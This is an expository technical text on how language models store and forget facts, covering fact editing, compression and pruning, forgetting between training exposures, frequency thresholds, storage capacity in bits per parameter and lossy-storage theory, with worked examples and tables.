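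Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts at nearly every layer they tried, with average scores above 96% at all but the last. Since each layer adds its output to a running sum, an edit can outweigh an old answer without removing it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues accept tracing as evidence of where information is present during a computation, but their results show that it doesn't indicate which weights to change.

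Attempts to read individual facts from individual units have been less successful. Interpretability researchers spent six to seven person-months studying one narrow case, how the open model Pythia 2.8B looks up which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. They reduced the lookup to two attention layers that join the parts of a name and five feed-forward layers that turn the joined name into a sport. This reduced model was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes, but they couldn't assign the lookup to particular units or even to one layer. The sport became gradually easier to read through all five feed-forward layers. This didn't fit the hypothesis that the first layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers look up the code, because the sport should then be unreadable until the lookup starts.

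The researchers concluded that there may be no more structure to find. An athlete's sport is a nearly arbitrary fact, so training need not arrange the entries in an order that people can follow. The study also had too little data to determine what each unit does, because it covered only 1,500 facts and each of the five layers has about 10,000 units.

Later work has made the location of facts look even less fixed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated causal tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, and again found a band of layers, 3 to 10, where feed-forward computation mattered much more than attention. But in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers at the last subject token. It also argues that the earlier tracing method did not suppress attention enough,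 which would make attention look less important than it is.

Both arrangements are possible in theory. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial set of facts if it has roughly as many attention weights or feed-forward weights as there are facts. The model can substitute one kind of storage for the other. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, built feed-forward layers that return a chosen set of facts without any training, but they say it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

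### Rounding and pruning the weights

If rare facts are stored as weak traces, damaging a network's weights should erase those facts before common facts and general skills. Researchers can test this without locating the traces.

The crowded matrix from the last section, with 1,000 facts at strength 10 and 9,000 at strength 1, shows why. Its weights have a typical size of 0.33. Suppose an engineer rounds each weight to the nearest of four allowed values, to store it in two bits. With well-chosen values, the typical rounding error is about 0.11. Because cues and answers have length 1, the errors in a million weights combine into an error of about 0.11 in every score, whatever the strength of the fact. For a frequent fact, the correct answer scores more than 8 above the next-best answer, so rounding can't change the result. For the few rare facts that the matrix recalls correctly, the gap is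 only about 0.2 on average, and rounding will make many of those answers wrong.

Engineers damage real models in this way to make them cheaper to run. Quantization rounds the weights, and pruning deletes weights or whole layers. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization usually lowered factual recall modestly, with larger losses in smaller models, and occasionally improved it. These results cover recall as a whole, so they don't show whether rare facts are lost first.

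In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how compression affects recall of facts about popular and obscure subjects, using 11 compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of known popularity, and measured the share of its original accuracy that each popularity group kept. The models remained most accurate on popular subjects until compression ruined them, but obscure subjects lost a smaller share of their original accuracy. When pruning removed half the weights in a regular pattern, the obscure group's retention was 22.7 to 39.5 percentage points above the average for all questions, while the popular group's was 3.6 to 14.4 points below it. With 4-bit quantization, the groups mostly stayed within about 5 points of the average.

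The results were similar when the researchers counted only answers that were right before compression and wrong afterwards. With 5% of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about other subjects. On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, the order of the groups was less consistent.

These results count against the simple prediction, but they don't settle it, because a correct answer needn't come from a trace. A model can sometimes guess an obscure person's country from the name, and compression may leave the basis for such guesses intact. In this invented example, compression erases every trace of the rare facts and only half the traces of the common ones:

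| Correct answers per 100 questions | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before: from a trace + from a guess | 40 + 5 | 5 + 10 |
| After: from a trace + from a guess | 20 + 5 | 0 + 10 |
| Share of correct answers kept | 56% | 67% |

The obscure group looks more robust even though it has lost all its specific information. Wu and colleagues' measures can't distinguish this case from one in which the rare traces survive. The rare facts a model does recall may not be especially weak either. In a well-trained matrix, an entry is just strong enough to be retrieved over competing entries, which could leave rare and common facts with similar margins. Many margins do seem small. Even mild compression, which had little effect on standard scores, turned 22–35% of previously correct PopQA answers into errors.

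*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) points the other way. It studies models that have separate lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and compresses those tables. Among the PopQA questions that a Qwen model originally answered correctly, compression caused more errors on less popular subjects. The odds of a new error fell by about a third for each unit on the popularity scale (coefficient −0.43, interval −0.71 to −0.12). However, the compression damaged the tables, not the weights that all facts share.

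### Removing little-used directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on loss curvature that comes closer to targeting rare information than rounding or pruning, which aren't designed to do so. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A shift of size δ along a direction with curvature h raises a trained model's loss by roughly ½hδ².

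A direction that only one memorised passage depends on can have high curvature for that passage and almost none on average. For example, a curvature of 100 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest averages 0.0001. A curvature of only 1 for half of all passages and zero for the rest averages 0.5, which is 5,000 times as much. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts the ones that many passages depend on at the top and the ones that only a single passage depends on near the bottom.

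Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and rewrote each matrix as a weighted sum of outer products, ordered from high to low curvature. They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, keeping the top products that made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. The model still wrote coherent text but predicted ordinary text somewhat worse.

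| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still answer open-book questions by finding the answer in a text, so its losses on closed-book questions were mainly losses of stored information. The drop in mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original solution but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised sums as if they were facts, or exact calculation may depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

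They also compared 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy changed by a few points at most on the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the least frequent, such as a company's chief executive. The theory of weak traces predicts this, but the frequency ranking was only approximate. It came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and was based on a property that correlates with frequency, not on frequency itself. It doesn't separate rare from common facts within a relation, so Apple's chief executive counts the same as an obscure firm's. The relations also differ in how easily a model can guess the answer.

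None of these compression and curvature experiments measured how often each fact appeared in the training data. A direct test would need a model trained on a corpus where mentions have been counted, like the version of Wikipedia that Gottesman and colleagues annotated. Researchers could then pick facts that share a single relation and that the model can recall but couldn't easily guess, damage the weights in small steps, and record whether the model loses the rarely mentioned facts first.

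## How often a fact must be seen to be kept

Exposures to real facts are hard to count, so several research groups have invented facts and inserted them into the training text. They know the model has not seen these facts before, and they control how often and when it sees them. They can then track what the model retains of a fact from one exposure to the next, which isn't possible once training has finished.

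### What one exposure does

Suppose a model gives "Oslo" a probability of 1% after the words "Boris was born in", and the next training passage states that he was born in Oslo. The gradient step raises the probability, perhaps to 1.2%, and also slightly changes the model's predictions about other facts with overlapping cues. The training program calculates the next step from different passages, without checking whether the model still predicts "Oslo", so a change that improves its predictions on those passages can lower that probability. Over thousands of steps, such changes undo part of the gain.

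Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this process in OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions and the exact order of the training text. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed OLMo's pretraining with these passages mixed in. Of these, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, and 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated exposures were 100 steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens of ordinary text. At every step, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model assigned to phrases completing three kinds of sentence, which were sentences from the passages, paraphrases of those sentences, and conclusions that combined several of them.

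The log probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell only part of the way back, so the next exposure added to what was left. The first exposure produced the largest gain, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. Sentences in their original wording gained the most, and conclusions that required combining facts gained the least.

The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. But a version already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long training runs help because they contain more exposures to more facts, not because the model gets better at learning from each one.

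### How fast the gain fades

After the last exposure, Chang and colleagues continued training on ordinary text for about 1,500 steps and measured how much of the accumulated gain remained. The gain faded quickly at first, then more slowly. They call the relationship a power law, although they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 7B model midway through pretraining, the slope for repeated sentences was about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in steps removed another quarter of the original gain. On that line, about 60% remains after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. *FOREVER* (2026), a study of models trained on a series of new tasks, also found that forgetting slowed over time, with an early rate about seven times the later one.

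Identical repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences, but the 7B model usually lost those gains faster. By the end of the main experiment, the two conditions had reached similar levels. The difference in forgetting isn't very robust, since it reversed in the 1B model midway through pretraining and mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the 7B model with smaller batches.

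Different wordings of a fact strengthen the same stored memory, but different languages may not. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual models on invented facts and measured how much exposure in one language helped in the other. In a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in one language improved answers in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. The figure was 5.9% for a 7B model. It was about zero even between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, so differences in grammar or culture can't be the only reason facts transfer poorly. A fact that is common in Arabic text can therefore still be effectively rare when someone asks about it in English.

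### A toy model of trace strength

Because traces fade, the interval between exposures can matter more than their total number. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to a trace, and a fraction r of the trace survives until the next exposure. The strength is 1 after the first exposure, 1 + r after the second and 1 + r + r² after the third. As exposures continue, it approaches

1 / (1 − r)

| Exposures | r = 0.9 (short interval) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 (long interval) |
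|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

If the right answer needs a strength of 3 to score higher than the alternatives, the model recalls the frequent fact from the fourth exposure on but never recalls the rare one, however long training lasts. Training on the same corpus ten times gives the rare fact ten times as many exposures, but they are just as far apart, so its trace stays at a strength of 1.1.

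Real networks don't lose a fixed fraction in each interval, so the toy model only illustrates the argument. A rough calculation with the line that Chang and colleagues fitted leads to a similar conclusion. If the gain from each exposure fades along that line independently of the others, the trace settles at a strength of about 28 for exposures 100 steps apart, 3.4 for 1,000 steps and 1.1 for 10,000. The toy model gives frequent facts a much lower strength, only 2.5 when 60% survives every 100 steps. They do better in this calculation because forgetting slows over time, so the remains of hundreds of old exposures add up.

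The fitted line reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues propose that a model can't learn a fact if exposures to it are further apart than some such threshold, because the model loses each gain before the next exposure. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, a threshold of 100 billion would keep the model from learning facts with fewer than about 100 evenly spaced mentions.

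That number is uncertain. The experiment followed forgetting for only 1,500 steps, and the estimate extends the line to more than sixteen times that length. A true power law never reaches zero, so if forgetting kept slowing, some of each gain would always survive and there would be no strict threshold. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies between facts. They also measured probabilities and didn't test whether the model would produce the right answer.

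When they trained with 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, the model gained more from each exposure but lost the gain sooner, and the estimated threshold fell to about 3 billion tokens. They conclude that large batches help models keep facts. But Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found similar final accuracy at batch sizes from 256 to 1,024, with a slight advantage for small batches in some runs. With small batches, the larger gain per exposure may roughly make up for the faster forgetting.

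Developers could deliberately choose the intervals between repetitions of a fact. *When to Review* (2026) describes a training method that repeats each example according to how well the model currently retains it. The method recovered older knowledge that models lost when developers simply continued training them on new text.

### Gains and losses over a whole run

Experiments with invented facts cover a few thousand training steps. The best evidence for real facts over a whole run comes from the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on their annotated Wikipedia. They tested a 1B model on PopQA every 20,000 steps and compared its answers with the number of passages in each interval that mentioned both the subject and the value. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong.

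The model both learned and forgot facts throughout training. It learned 8% of the facts with one to ten shared passages and forgot 5.2% of those with more than a thousand. It still did better on frequent facts overall, but frequency alone didn't determine which facts it kept. *Rewriting History* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing the training text. Adding documents about a fact usually helped the model learn it and removing them usually hindered it, with exceptions in both cases.

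Some rare facts that a model appears to have learned may be guesses. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which measures how recall changes with the number of encounters, notes that a model can sometimes work out an answer from related text that doesn't state the fact. Gottesman and colleagues also found that the timing of learning differed by relation. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but the most about religions between 60,000 and 80,000. If two answers have nearly the same score, a small change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other, so a fact that seems forgotten may still be stored almost as strongly as before.

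The model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest, possibly because smaller updates erase less of what it has already stored. Chang and colleagues found slower forgetting late in OLMo's pretraining, and the difference disappeared when they used the same learning rate at every stage. Slower forgetting late in training would also favour facts that happen to appear near the end of the run.

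In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tried to find out how many exposures a fact needs by adjusting the number during training. They pretrained a 1B model on 210 billion tokens and, every 1,000 steps, checked the probability it gave to facts about invented subjects. If the probability was off target, their program changed how often those facts appeared in later text. The program devoted 26 million tokens to the subjects, and the final model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. In the same run, they inserted the answers to benchmark questions. Four insertions spread over the run raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19.

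### Weak trace or no trace

When a model fails to recall a rare fact, its weights may contain a trace of the fact too weak to make the right answer outscore its rivals, or no usable trace at all. If there is a weak trace, the right answer should still be more probable than if the model had never seen the fact, and a hint or a list of options might be enough to elicit it. Otherwise, the model's answer can only be a guess based on the relation and whatever other information about the subject is stored in the weights.

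The results of Bordt and Pawelczyk are consistent with a weak trace that grows with exposure. So are those of Gaber and colleagues, who showed their models each invented fact 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one or both languages. On multiple-choice questions, models that had never seen the facts scored around chance, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

Gottesman and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before a question that the model had answered correctly at some point in training. The model gave the false answer more often if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. Among facts that a model can recall, rare ones therefore seem easier to override.

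Gu and colleagues found a much more abrupt effect. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text in different proportions. Given a person's name and a relation, such as birth city, a model had to produce the exact value. The table shows the accuracy of a 70M-parameter model after training on 32 billion tokens of a mixture that included 320,000 people. Guessing would give about 0.4%.

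| Share of biographies in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training didn't help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so that each person appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near the level of guessing. The change at the threshold can be sharp. With the same share of biographies, a 410M model reached 39.8% accuracy when the set contained 720,000 people but only 1.2% when it contained 800,000. Both runs used the same total amount of biographical text, so each person appeared only a tenth less often in the larger set.

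Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited storage space. Storage and loss can both be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. Storing one bit about a person who appears once in every 100 million tokens reduces loss by one bit per 100 million tokens. If a bit used for general patterns in web text reduces loss by two bits over the same stretch, the model does best to use all its space for web text and store nothing about these people. A larger model already has room for the most useful patterns, so its next bit of web text might reduce loss by only 0.9 bits, which makes the biographies a better use of space. Since everyone in the set appears equally often, they all become worth storing at the same point.

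From this argument, they derived how the lowest frequency worth storing depends on the model's capacity M:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The parameter α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Its estimated value of 0.283 predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the relationship between a model's size and the lowest frequency at which it can learn a fact. A test with biographies of unequal frequency measured an exponent of 1.152, which means that doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that appear a little less than half as often.

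For small models trained for a long time on a uniform set of facts, the absence of any usable trace below the threshold is a better explanation than the scoring. Scoring can create a threshold because an exact-answer test gives no credit until a trace is stronger than its rivals. In the toy model, this makes accuracy jump suddenly even though the trace grows smoothly. Multiple-choice questions are more sensitive to weak traces, which may be part of the reason Gaber and colleagues saw a gradual rise. But Gu and colleagues also found the transition in the loss on biographies, and that loss should fall gradually if weak traces were building up.

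The evidence for a threshold is weaker for real facts. Gu and colleagues estimated a popularity threshold for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by finding the level above which accuracy on PopQA reached 60%. The threshold fell as models grew, as predicted, but this method would find a threshold even if accuracy rose smoothly with popularity. They expect the transition to be less visible in mixed real data, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency. Averaging over many facts with different sharp thresholds could then produce a gradual curve.

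The theory also assumes a model that uses its capacity as well as possible, whereas Chang and colleagues observed ordinary training over a few thousand steps. A rare fact may leave a weak trace just after an exposure and almost none by the time it appears again, in which case the theory and the observations would both be correct, but at different points in training.

### Why related facts compete

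How well a model retains a fact between two exposures depends on what it trains on in between, as well as how much. Suppose the matrix memory already returns Lisbon for Anna, whose cue overlaps with Boris's by 0.5, and now trains on the fact that Boris was born in Oslo. Before this step, it gives Oslo a probability of 20% for Boris and Lisbon 30%. In units of the step size, training raises Boris's score for Oslo by the error, 0.8, and lowers his score for Lisbon by 0.3. Half of each change carries over to Anna, so her score for Oslo rises by 0.4 and her score for Lisbon falls by 0.15. Lisbon's lead over Oslo for Anna therefore shrinks by 0.55.

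If the memory instead trains on a band's record label, the cue might overlap with Anna's by only 0.05. The memory gives Lisbon almost no probability as a record label, so the training step barely lowers Lisbon's score. The step raises the label's score for Anna by at most 0.05, and the memory is unlikely to return a record label as her birthplace anyway. Training on related facts does more damage because their cues are more alike and they share the same possible answers.

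Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, observed facts competing with one another in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. They trained the models on 23 relations, one after another, with 10,000 facts for each, and repeated the cycle many times. The models' recall of countries' official languages fell further after they studied related material, such as people's native languages, than after they studied occupations or record labels.

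Neural networks can abruptly lose old knowledge as they learn something new, classically when they train on one kind of material at a time. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, networks that started from random weights forgot each relation almost as soon as they moved on to the next, and repeating the cycle hardly helped. Pretrained models also forgot at first but gradually came to retain all the relations as the cycles continued.

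Even the pretrained models had sudden collapses in recall, mostly after training on a relation with very few possible answers, such as continents. Recall often returned at the next step, when the models trained on a different relation, before they had seen the lost facts again, so the traces must have survived while other answers temporarily scored higher. Mixing several relations made the collapses shallower and less frequent. Ordinary pretraining mixes its text far more thoroughly, which probably explains why facts in a language model usually fade gradually instead of all at once.

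Mixing doesn't remove the competition between similar subjects. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of invented people who shared some facts and differed in others. The researchers continued training several models on sentences about these people, varying how much more often one member of each pair appeared. They then asked questions whose clues fitted only one of the two. The larger the imbalance, the more the models' preference shifted towards the person seen more often, and the trend had the same direction in all nine runs.

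## How much a model can hold, and what lossy storage does to rare facts

Facts compete because they share a limited number of weights. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits of information, and weights in trained networks hold far less. Several groups have measured how much by training small models on data whose information content they knew exactly. They usually find about two bits per parameter for facts that appear very often in training. If there are more facts than the weights can hold, the model has to drop some or store them imprecisely, and information theory gives the lowest error rate it can achieve.

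### Counting bits in invented biographies

A value drawn at random from K equally likely possibilities carries log₂ K bits, so a birth city drawn from a list of 200 carries 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a random birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). Together these values carry

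log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The researchers wrote the biographies as English sentences in varied wording and trained GPT-2-style models only on these. They then added up the loss on the values, leaving out phrases such as "was born in", and subtracted the total from the 47.6 bits.

Suppose a model has learned the list of 200 cities but nothing about Anna. It gives her birthplace, Lisbon, a probability of 1/200, which is a loss of 7.6 bits, so it gets no credit. If it gives Lisbon a probability of 1/2, the loss is one bit and it gets credit for the other 6.6. The count therefore excludes general knowledge of which values are possible, but includes partial knowledge of a person that an exact-answer test would miss. Allen-Zhu and Li treated names the same way, since a model also has to store which of 160 million possible names occur. They proved that, apart from minor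 terms, a model needs at least as many bits in its weights as this count to reach a given loss.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow, and for many kinds of invented values. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models recalled almost everything. Removing all the feed-forward layers made no difference, which agrees with the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention weights can store facts too.

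At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or almost 300 million of these biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, but they have only a rough estimate of how much those texts contain.

### Fewer exposures, rounding and junk

With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call such facts rare, although a fact that appears on the web only once or twice gets far fewer exposures. The network's design also began to matter. Removing the feed-forward layers now cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, and the plain feed-forward layers in GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the "gated" ones in Llama and Mistral models. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* therefore uses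 100 exposures to compare architectures, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of biography test to models that run their layers repeatedly.

Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left capacity unchanged, so these models used about a quarter of the 8 bits in each weight. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may require training that accounts for the rounding.

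Most web text contains little worth remembering, so training a model only on useful facts is unrealistic. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained models on a mixture that drew one eighth of its tokens from the useful biographies and seven eighths from junk biographies of 100 million other people. Each of these other people appeared so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. The table compares the capacity left for useful facts with the capacity after 100 exposures and no junk.

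| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk unmarked | Useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | about the same |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | not reported |

At 100 exposures, models trained with the junk stored only about 0.05 bits per parameter of useful knowledge, even though they saw the useful biographies just as often as before. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, so having more text between exposures alone doesn't explain the loss. The matrix memory suggests a reason. Facts it already predicts well hardly change its weights, but a stream of new people keeps producing large errors, and each correction disturbs what the weights already hold.

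The researchers put a special token at the start of each useful passage, much as a web crawl could put "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia article. They gave the models no other indication of which text was worth learning. In the matrix memory, the token may give useful cues a component that junk cues lack, so that corrections for junk overlap less with the useful cues. The marked facts still had at least 100 exposures each, so the result doesn't show that naming a reliable source would help a model retain a fact that appears only once.

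Developers can remove text instead of marking it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work in which pruning the training data made better use of a model's limited memory. But pruning by usefulness would tend to remove the obscure pages that state rare facts, unless the filter can tell them from junk.

### Real facts and random tokens

The figure of two bits per parameter comes from artificial biographies. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a real table of ten million companies, with entries such as founding date, legal representative and office longitude. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be given and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. For models of 30 million to 500 million parameters, capacity grew in proportion to the number of non-embedding parameters.

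More passes over the data helped at first and then stopped helping, according to the fitted formula

C = C* − α·e^(−β·passes)

where C* is the final capacity and α and β are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to the 95% standard.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and extrapolated the linear trend to all of its roughly 15 billion facts. They estimated that memorising them in 100 passes would take a model with 1 trillion parameters outside the embeddings, or about 67 parameters per fact. At one bit per parameter, the invented biographies need only eight to ten parameters per fact. Much of the difference may arise because a book's author or a company's representative takes more information to specify than one of 200 cities. The estimate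 is also uncertain because it extrapolates from models at least two thousand times smaller.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but for a different quantity. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which have nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to write it, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. They enlarged the dataset until the total number of bits memorised stopped growing.

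The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. These figures measure how well a model can continue a sequence it has already seen, in the original order, not whether it can connect a name to a value in a newly worded question. A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore doesn't mean a model can answer almost twice as many factual questions as the biography experiments suggest. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses factual accuracy to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

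On either figure, a language model can store very little of each page in its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens of training text. General patterns in language take up part of that space. In experiments on ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then retained less about specific ones as they began to learn general patterns.

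### Whether two bits is a real limit

Measured capacity may understate what a network can hold if the network was poorly trained. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies trained too briefly and adjusted too few settings. Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a random set. Each fact had three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and value. They trained on all the facts at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and used an automated search to choose settings such as the learning rate.

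The required width, the length of the vector for each token, grew from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. For large sets, doubling the number of facts added only about two to the width. Basareh and colleagues describe this as exponential growth in capacity and contrast it with the proportional growth that earlier studies found.

The contrast mostly disappears when the parameter count includes the embeddings. At a width of 19, the attention and feed-forward layers have 4,617 parameters, and the facts contain about 150 bits per parameter. A 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be elsewhere. The embedding table has one row for each of the 16,640 people or things in the dataset and accounts for 99% of all parameters. With the embeddings included, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter in all six of the larger datasets, and the figure showed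 signs of levelling off.

This is close to the result of Allen-Zhu and Li, although the two groups used different data, different models and very different amounts of training. The layers can hold facts about as densely as the table can. This matters because Basareh and colleagues gave each new subject its own row in the table, whereas a real language model has a fixed vocabulary and builds most names from fragments. When they also tested 9,216 facts about only 96 subjects, connected by 96 relations, the required width rose to 45 and the embeddings made up only a quarter of the parameters. By the same count, that network stored about 1.8 bits per parameter.

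Reaching the limit takes a lot of training. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of steps needed for perfect recall rose steeply as the network approached the smallest workable width. When they trained on a random sample of the examples at each step instead of all of them, unlucky samples caused sudden jumps in the loss, and the networks needed to be wider. Ordinary pretraining uses only a small part of the data at each step, so large models probably store fewer facts than a perfectly trained network of the same size could.

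### Facts that a model could derive

A count in bits assumes that a model uses no space for facts it could work out from others. If a model stores that Anna is Boris's sister, it needs no extra bits to answer who Boris's sister is, provided it can use the fact in both directions. Lu and colleagues tested whether models save space this way. They trained one model to give a company's registration number from its name and the name from the number. They trained another on the same number of facts, but with different companies in each direction. The two models memorised about the same share of their facts, so the overlap saved no space. Models also saved no space when they learned the differences between companies' longitudes alongside the longitudes themselves, although they could have computed those differences. They saved space only when closely related facts had the same form, such as a company's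 type and the code for that type.

Basareh and colleagues found that whether transformers store structured facts more compactly than random ones depends on training. They tested symmetric relations, such as "sibling", and relations that follow from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these datasets required networks as wide as random facts did. When they tuned more settings, structured datasets of 360 or more facts required narrower networks than random ones. Transformers can therefore exploit such regularities, at least at this tiny scale, but standard training may not find the compact solution. A large model may use part of its capacity to store several versions of the same well-known fact, which leaves less for obscure ones.

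### Storing every fact imprecisely

When a memory is too small for all the facts, the obvious solution is to store as many as possible exactly and ignore the rest. For counting correct answers, this isn't the best solution. Suppose a memory has one bit for three yes-or-no facts. It could store the first fact and guess the other two, which gives an average error of one third. Or it could store whichever answer is in the majority and return it for all three questions. Of the eight possible combinations, two have three equal answers and cause no errors, and six have one exception and cause one error in three. The average error is

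6/8 × 1/3 = 25%

The second scheme makes fewer errors, but it doesn't contain any of the three facts. The single bit depends on all of them, and each answer is right only three times in four.

Information theory calls this lossy storage. The rate is the number of bits that the memory uses per fact, and the distortion D is the share of stored facts that it returns wrongly. For facts with K equally likely values, the lowest rate that allows a distortion of D is

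R(D) = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

where h₂(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The formula applies for values of D from 0 to 1 − 1/K, the error rate of a random guess.

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) explain the formula by counting. If each of M facts has K possible answers, there are K^M possible lists of answers, so storing the right list exactly takes M log₂ K bits. If a share D of the answers may be wrong, one stored list can stand for many true lists. There are about 2^(M·h₂(D)) ways to choose which answers are wrong, and each of the DM wrong answers can take K − 1 values. The memory only has to identify the group that contains the true list, which saves h₂(D) + D log₂(K − 1) bits per fact.

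When each fact has K = 10 possible values, such as a random digit assigned to each person, exact storage takes 3.32 bits per fact. The table compares the best possible lossy code with a memory that stores as many facts exactly as it can and guesses the rest.

| Bits per fact | Errors with the best lossy code | Errors with exact storage of some facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.2 | 1% | 3% |
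| 1.6 | 28% | 47% |
| 1 | 42% | 63% |
| 0.32 | 65% | 81% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

At 1 bit per fact, the second memory has room for 1/3.32 = 30% of the facts. It guesses the other 70% and gets nine in ten of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 63%. The lossy code lowers the error rate to about 42%, but it has to encode many facts together to get that close to the limit, as the majority bit did for three.

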